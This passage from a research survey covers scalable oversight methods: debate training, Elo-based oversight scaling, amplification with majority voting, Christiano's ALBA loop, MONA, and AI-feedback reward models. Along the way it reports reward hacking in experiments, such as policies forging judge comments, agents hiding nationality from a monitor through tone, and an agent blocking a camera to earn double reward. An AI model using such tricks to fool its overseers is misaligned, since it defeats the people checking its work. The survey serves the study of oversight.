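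These experiments used debate only to judge fixed models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit the judge. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The same policy also learned to act as a critic and try to convince the judge that a solution was wrong. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not for training.

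Without the critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution did this. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed close to that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more because a designer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

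The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They believe debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. The drawback of the limit is that some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to win by bluffing, including by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. This is some of the best evidence so far that a better procedure can compensate for a weaker overseer. However, the experiments covered only mathematics, and the judge and policy came from the same family of models. It's unclear whether a critic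 would help as much with questions that have no definite answer.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

An overseer that can judge a slightly stronger agent may still fail against a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. If the opponent's rating in the game is $E_H$ and the guard's is $E_G$, the guard wins with probability

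$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The guard wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, 24% if its rating is 200 points lower, 9% if 400 points lower, and 1% if 800 points lower.

A player's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, and the rules may favour one side. Engels and colleagues estimated general ability and game-specific ratings for a range of language models in four games. In debate, more capable models were better judges but had little advantage as debaters. In a game about hiding a flaw in a program, ability helped the attackers more than the guards, mostly because stronger attackers more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

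Designers could also bridge a large gap between overseer and agent in several steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only up to a point. Suppose the total gap in general ability is 400 points, game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

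Engels and colleagues estimate the overall success of such chains for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a war game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. They are too low for serious use, but they shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the games are simple, the measure of general ability comes from people's votes on chatbot answers, and role-playing an escape differs from attempting one. The debate figure also holds only if the two debaters really oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

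### Removing mistakes by voting

Amplification can compound mistakes even when every copy of the model is trying to help, because one wrong part can make the whole answer wrong. In the box puzzle, suppose the model gets 1% of the simplest questions wrong. If mistakes are independent, an answer that combines two simple answers is wrong about 2% of the time. After six doublings, it depends on 64 simple answers, and the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.99^{64}$, or about 47%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where the amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below.

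In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification to counter this. The simplest version asks three copies the same question and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With $p=0.01$, this is about 0.03%, which is 34 times lower than a single copy's error rate. Combining two such answers raises the error rate to only 0.06%, and another vote would reduce it again. As long as a single copy is wrong less than about 20% of the time, voting before each combination removes more errors than combining the answers adds.

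All of this depends on the copies making mistakes independently. Suppose that half of each copy's mistakes come from questions that mislead every copy. Then all three are wrong together on 0.5% of questions, so the vote is wrong at least that often, about 17 times as often as with independent mistakes. Even if only a tenth of the mistakes are shared, the vote is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and adding copies can't bring this below 0.1%. Voting can also increase the error rate. On a question where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

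*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models and found that they share many mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models, even when their designs and developers differed. Mistakes may therefore become more alike as models improve.

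*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting didn't always select it. The weaker models probably account for some of the shortfall, but models that were wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Models' errors also overlapped in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

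Copies of a single model are probably even more alike, since they differ only in the random choices they make while writing an answer.

Shared mistakes also affect how a model grades others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest. This inflated the scores of weaker models, which got credit for wrong answers that matched the key, and lowered the scores of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the first model had got wrong. A weak overseer that grades against its own answers would therefore penalise a stronger agent for correct answers that differ from its own.

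Human judges may be more independent of one another than model judges are. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among human participants raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried. None of their methods for combining model judges significantly improved accuracy.

Many tasks also have no single correct answer to vote on. Christiano suggested that three copies could discuss a decision, propose one action each, and vote on which proposals they approve of. This works only if good copies can recognise a good proposal. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell them apart, the group will do no better than a single copy. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also talk them into a harmful choice.

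### Can hard judgements be split into easier ones?

Amplification works only if hard judgements can be broken into parts that a weaker system can judge. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely. In their example, a person must choose between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate the construction costs, forecast how many people would use each route, and look for groups that a design would serve badly. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters.

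Splitting a question among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, they can still provide a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the rivalries of a human team. But the advantage has to persist from one training round to the next. If splitting questions stops helping once the model is as good as a competent graduate, training will stall at about that level.

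Some problems depend on how the parts interact. Suppose a program has 100 components and a reviewer checks each one separately. A security hole that appears only when two components run together would escape all 100 checks. Checking every pair takes 4,950 reviews, which copies of a model could manage. Checking every group of three takes 161,700, and a fault could involve four or more components. A good engineer would examine only the suspicious combinations, but the weaker system may lack the skill to identify them.

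When a task is split among assistants, they can also lose sight of its purpose. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano broadly endorsed as a guide to his proposals, gives the example of a company that wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants suggests increasing the number of views, and another does this by counting every view three times. Each group does what it was asked, but the result is useless. Giving each group more context would reduce such misunderstandings, but it would also make each group's question larger and harder to check.

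The prime-number example suggests that much depends on who splits the question. An overseer can easily check whether $x$ is prime by running the fast test, each step of which is ordinary arithmetic, but can't check the answer when a dishonest debater splits the question into ranges. In iterated amplification, H or a model trained to imitate H chooses the split, which gives some protection. An agent that explains its own work chooses how to present it, and may choose a form that the overseer can't check.

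A more basic difficulty is that some knowledge doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. A model trained on millions of medical scans may recognise a disease from a faint pattern, without any chain of reasoning that a person or weaker model could follow. Copies of a weaker model could discuss the scan for years and still miss the disease, so amplification can't replace informed oversight in such cases.

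*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects more broadly that Christiano can often answer a single criticism by adjusting the scheme, but the adjustment seems to make another problem worse. It finds no version that solves all the problems at once. Question size may be an example, since smaller questions are easier to judge and leave less room for manipulation but lose the context and intuition that make a capable model useful.

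No experiment has yet shown whether amplification can make an overseer strong enough to judge work that people can't. The algorithmic tasks were designed to split perfectly, and researchers could check the answers to the mathematics and programming problems. A designer could at least compare the amplified system with a single copy on increasingly hard questions, with known answers hidden from both, to find where amplification stops helping. If the advantage disappears on questions well below the agent's level, the amplified overseer's labels for harder work are unlikely to be much better than a single copy's.

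## Can the four techniques be joined in one training loop?

An amplified overseer is too slow for everyday work, so its main use is to train a fast agent that is better than the agent copies that make it up. Christiano's ALBA proposal, from February 2016, repeats this in a loop in which an overseer trains an agent, many copies of that agent form a stronger overseer, and the stronger overseer trains a better agent.

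### The ALBA loop

ALBA produces a sequence of fast agents, $A^1$, $A^2$, $A^3$ and so on, and a sequence of slow overseers, $B^0$, $B^1$, $B^2$ and so on. The superscripts count rounds, and $B^0$ is a human. Each round has three steps:

1. The overseer $B^{n-1}$ judges a small share of the episodes of a new agent, $A^n$. The agent trains on these labels and on many unlabelled episodes.
2. The designer limits $A^n$, for example by restricting how long it can think, so that it stays less capable than $B^{n-1}$.
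3. Many copies of $A^n$ work together for much longer than a single copy would. This group is the next overseer, $B^n$.

Step 3 is amplification, and the other three techniques belong to step 1. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning lets the agent learn even though the overseer rarely provides labels, informed oversight makes the overseer harder to fool, and adversarial training looks for failures that would not show up in ordinary episodes. For informed oversight, Christiano suggested a second model that shares the agent's parameters and explains its actions. The agent can also start by imitating the amplified system, but *Paul's research agenda FAQ* warns against reading the proposal as imitation alone. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from training the agent to earn approval and to answer detailed questions about its reasons.

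The limit in step 2 cancels some or all of the capability that amplification adds. In a simplified example, capability is a single number, a person scores 10, and each agent reaches 80% of its overseer's score. If amplification adds 50%, then $A^1$ scores 8, $B^1$ scores 12, $A^2$ scores 9.6 and $B^2$ scores 14.4. The third agent, at about 11.5, is the first to outperform the person. If amplification adds only 20%, $B^1$ scores 9.6 and $A^2$ scores 7.7, so the second agent is worse than the first. In this example, amplification has to add at least 25% in every round to keep the agents from getting worse.

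### The induction

An agent is aligned, in the sense that matters here, if it is trying to help its operator and not to undermine them. It can still make mistakes. The argument that every agent in the sequence is aligned uses two claims:

- **The oversight lemma.** If $B^{n-1}$ is aligned, and the training works as intended, then $A^n$ is aligned.
- **The bootstrapping lemma.** If $A^n$ is aligned, then the group made of its copies, $B^n$, is aligned.

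The human $B^0$ is aligned by assumption. The oversight lemma then implies that $A^1$ is aligned, the bootstrapping lemma implies that $B^1$ is aligned, and the two lemmas alternate in this way through $A^2$ and for as many rounds as the designer wants. The designer never has to align a very powerful system from scratch, because there is always an aligned overseer slightly more capable than the agent in training.

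When Christiano restated the scheme in 2017, he said that neither lemma had been formalised and that it might not be possible to formalise them completely. He thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%, that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned agents as capable as any others.

The oversight lemma has the most demanding requirements. The overseer has to recognise bad behaviour, the agent has to learn from a small number of verdicts, and it has to keep behaving well in situations that training never covered. Christiano called this last requirement the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme.

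A smarter overseer who can read the agent's reasoning may not be enough during training either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including a line of thought about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The agent can therefore mislead the overseer without planning to, and its reasoning would contain no hostile plan for the overseer to find.

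### How errors grow from round to round

The induction treats each agent as either aligned or not, but a real agent might be aligned on nearly every input. Suppose that $A^1$ goes badly wrong on 0.01% of inputs and that $B^1$ calls it 100 times for each judgement. If the errors are independent, the chance that $B^1$ meets at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{100}\approx 1\%$$

Suppose $A^2$ inherits this 1% error rate. The chance of at least one error in $B^2$'s 100 calls is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Over two rounds, the failure rate has risen from one input in 10,000 to most judgements.

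The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, because one bad answer in 100 may not change the final verdict, and $A^2$ may not be able to learn mistakes that follow no pattern. But it can also be too optimistic, since a policy that trains against $B^1$ may learn to exploit $B^1$'s errors.

Christiano's answer was to require amplification to make $B^n$ more reliable than $A^n$, by enough to make up for the number of calls. Reliability amplification, which in its simplest form is majority voting among copies, is meant to achieve this. With 100 calls per judgement, it has to remove about 99% of the errors in each round just to stop the error rate from rising.

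Shared mistakes make this target hard to reach. If a tenth of the errors affect every copy, voting can remove at most 90% of them. In the example, the error rate would then be about 0.1% for $B^1$, 1% for $B^2$, and 9.5% for $B^3$, so voting would delay the problem by a round or two. Adversarial training would have to find most of the shared mistakes before amplification multiplies them.

Some inputs might do more than cause a wrong answer. The *FAQ* gives the example of a strangely compelling argument that makes a whole group of aligned agents behave unpredictably. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for reducing the number of such inputs.

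Instructions may also become distorted as they pass through many levels of assistants. The *FAQ* replies that each agent should inherit a strong habit of caution as well as the wish to help, so that it asks its overseer whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. Christiano calls this property corrigibility. He expects that it is simple enough to learn and that a somewhat corrigible agent will want to become more so, which would make small errors shrink over the rounds instead of growing. This is an intuition, and he considers understanding it better one of the most important open problems in his programme. He would be much more pessimistic about the whole approach if corrigibility does not correct itself in this way.

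### One agent in both roles

Training a separate agent for every round is wasteful, because ten rounds of equal length would take ten times as long as one. But if each agent takes 20% as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together add only about 25% to the training time of the last one.

Christiano also described a version in which a single agent trains continuously while copies of it help the human judge it. He thought this more practical and closer to how people train models. But the agent could give the human slightly bad advice that raises its own reward. Training would then reinforce such advice, and the human's judgements would get worse. To prevent this, the human could sometimes judge without the agent's help, or take advice from an older saved version. Both remedies bring back some of the separate rounds. The single-agent version also makes it harder to keep the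 agent weaker than its overseer.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In Christiano's proposal, the agent tries to choose the action its overseer would rate highest. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google DeepMind of a method that gives the agent the same aim. The method is meant to stop the agent from using an early action to set up a later reward hack, even when the overseer would not notice the hack.

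Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, instead trains each action to maximise

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step when the agent takes it.

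In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for validity and correctness, and the program's reward was mainly the share of tests it passed. For example, trivial tests might be rated 0.8 and make it easy for the program to score 1, while thorough tests might be rated 0.9 and lead to a program score of 0.6. Ordinary training would base the reward for writing tests on the total, which is 1.8 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model would learn to write trivial tests. MONA would base that reward on the rating alone, so the model would learn to write thorough tests.

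The real results followed this pattern. The ordinary agent earned more reward, but its programs did worse than the MONA agent's on held-out, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, so MONA's advantage came from cutting the link between steps, not from better supervision.

Farquhar and colleagues also built a loan-approval task. A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. In the made-up data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The monitor rarely penalised this. The MONA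 agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

The third task was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one of the boxes, which let it push in two and collect the reward twice. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to do this, while a fully myopic one did not.

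MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected output for each test, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long programs. They expect such tricks to be easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, but that depends on each step being small enough for the overseer to judge. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, which made the programming experiment somewhat artificial.

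### What happens when the overseer is a better forecaster?

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer sets its approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision that followed each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone affected the frozen model's decisions. The researchers recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

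This could be a problem for combining MONA with amplification. Farquhar and colleagues warn about an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why. In an interview with Filan, David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, agreed that the method is weakest when the overseer knows enough to foresee that a plan will score well but not enough to see that it cheats. An overseer who couldn't foresee the high score would have no reason to approve the plan, and one who saw the cheating would reject it. Lindner considered an overseer between these two unlikely, but amplification raises an overseer's abilities gradually, so the overseer could pass through this stage.

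The tests also used approval that was easier to provide than an amplified overseer's would be. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested the camera task with a learned model supplying the approval. In the original researchers' released results for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent did not hack either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has hardly learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to hack. The longest of Heath's runs had about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

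Like ALBA, MONA has an overseer who rewards actions by predicting how good they will be, but it limits how far ahead training can optimise instead of limiting the agent's capability. It lacks ALBA's rounds of amplification, search for rare failures and special access to the agent's internal state. An agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but Farquhar and colleagues note that this might make single-step hacking more likely.

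### Principles, rubrics and judges that reason

AI feedback covers a different part of the loop by having models do the judging instead of humans. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Their method, Constitutional AI, started from a short list of written principles. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its answers using a principle, revised them, and was trained on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. A reward model trained on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

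Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, though, it began adding stock reassuring phrases to its answers, a mild form of reward hacking.

Like ALBA, Constitutional AI uses a model's judgement to train another version of the model. It also included some amplification, because the judge made better choices when it reasoned first. But humans contributed mostly a list of principles, and the method did not repeatedly build a stronger judge from the newly trained model. The provocative prompts tested the assistant, but no adversary searched for answers that would fool the reward model.

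By 2025, developers were using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to questions with no single answer that a program could check. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, often written by a strong model from an expert's answer. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A judge that finds only the first and third in an answer would give it 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Breaking the judgement into parts makes each part easier, as amplification is supposed to. But an answer could meet all three criteria and also recommend a dangerous drug, and it would lose no points unless the rubric covered that.

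Reasoning reward models use more computation to judge each answer. A model that DeepSeek described in 2025 writes its own principles for each question and criticises the answers before scoring them. Combining several of its judgements improved accuracy. *GRAM-R2*, a 2026 example, trained on its own labels and on written justifications. These models use amplification in the modest sense of more thinking time and more calls, and *GRAM-R2* also learns from unlabelled data. They usually see only the finished answer, so they lack informed oversight.

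Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) came closer to Christiano's single-agent version. The model used rubrics to compare its own answers, and its developers kept updating it as a judge with results from tasks that a program could check. They hoped that judgement learned on these tasks would carry over to the rest. The checkable tasks give the loop feedback from outside the model, which ALBA's later rounds would not have. Kimi K2's training does not require the overseer to be more capable than the agent, and it does not test whether the judge would stay reliable on work that people cannot check.

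The debate training by Kenton and colleagues arguably joined more of the parts than any of these, because its critic both attacked the solutions and helped the judge. But the experiment used the same judge throughout, so it covered only one round of oversight, not the induction.

### Does alignment survive amplification?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the most detailed case against the bootstrapping lemma. He argues that a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole. Good people could carry out the steps of a computer program by hand without knowing what the program is for, and their good intentions would have no influence on what it does. Similarly, if each agent in $B^n$ sees only a small piece of the work, the group may understand something that none of its members do.

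Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. The agents in his example know only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stop work after that day. He could not see how any number of them would invent the method unless they were blindly running a smarter program, and then they could not tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

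Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, and that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that add none. He agreed that aligned agents could still set up a harmful search without understanding it, for example by trying millions of plans and keeping the one they liked best. He also agreed that amplification works only if it can improve capability without such a search. The disagreement is mostly about whether difficult thinking can be split into steps that the agents understand, and Christiano wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks.

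The *FAQ* offers a speculative argument that it can. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic might prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If a person with an IQ 20 points lower needs 100 times as long for the same progress, someone with an IQ of 120 would need

$$2{,}000\times100^3 = 2\text{ billion years}$$

If the factor of 100 is right, this supports the idea that such a person could produce the proof, but nobody has measured that factor. A loop that needed close to this much thinking would also be far too slow. ALBA depends on training to shorten the work after every round.

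Yudkowsky's other main objection concerns rewards. Suppose a designer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. The designer can easily test that the program works, but will find it much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have no hidden aims that the person lacked. But Yudkowsky expected such an imitation to require an AI that was already dangerously powerful.

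Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He would use informed oversight to detect the hidden effect, and adversarial training, verification or inspection of the agent's internal state to handle rare cases. If someone showed him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. His answer to the objection to amplification therefore depends partly on the oversight lemma.

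Christiano emphasises that the gap between the best aligned system and the one in training is always small. This helps less in the first round, because a learning algorithm powerful enough to produce even a fairly limited general assistant might already be able to produce one with aims of its own, and there is no amplified overseer yet to detect them.

### Can anyone make the agents robust?

Shah, who also worked on MONA, agreed that reward learning, robustness and amplification were promising directions, but thought robustness was particularly hard to achieve. He said that even if researchers solved every problem they were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification, he could not explain how that would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust.

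Shah also doubted that the standard was necessary. Christiano wants methods that would work in the worst case, but Shah could imagine researchers spending years looking for such a guarantee without finding a solution or a proof that none exists. Meanwhile, the systems people actually train might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

Christiano defended the strict standard by arguing that people tend to be too optimistic when they judge that a future problem will probably be fine. If a guarantee is impossible, learning exactly why would help researchers choose a weaker goal. He hoped that no input would make agents actively try to cause harm, but he did not expect them to make good decisions on every input.

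The modest results of adversarial training so far seem to support Shah's pessimism about guarantees. They provide much less evidence for or against his more hopeful suggestion, because researchers cannot rule out failures that are too rare for them to find.

### The cost compared with ordinary training

Even a safe loop may go unused if it is too expensive. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, therefore judges each proposal on whether it can compete in training and in performance, as well as on alignment. ALBA's extra cost is mainly in training. Christiano's illustrative target was

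$$10\% + 0.01\% \times 1{,}000 = 20\%$$

where 10% is the slowdown from learned rewards and adversarial training, and the rest comes from consulting an overseer 1,000 times as expensive as the agent on one run in 10,000. His longer-term aim was for the extra share to shrink towards zero as systems improve.

The first term may be harder to achieve. For example, the hardened reward models of Bukharin and colleagues needed about three times the usual computing. But time spent on better rewards can also produce a better agent, in which case part of that time is not spent only on safety.

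An early idea for catching untrustworthy agents was to train a million varied agents and compare their predictions. Yudkowsky thought this would require a millionfold slowdown, which he rejected, though he was willing to consider a twentyfold one. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and had become pessimistic about the technique. He called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", a much stricter standard than he had suggested to Dai. He worried about slowdowns because developers who accepted more risk could avoid them and build more capable systems, and stopping those developers would take international coordination.

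MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that first looked like a mistake and later proved excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would have great difficulty learning such a move, because its overseer would not have foreseen the benefit. Filan doubted the example, since expert players seemed to see some sense in the move once it was played. He proposed training a Go program on the judgements of another program that plays like a good amateur, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. The same experiment could measure how much each round of ALBA gains.

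Christiano's scheme also covers only the parts of a system that learn by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns directly which actions to take. He thought systems that plan extensively with a model of the world would probably be an obstacle. A planning component would need its own aligned version, which he had not proposed.
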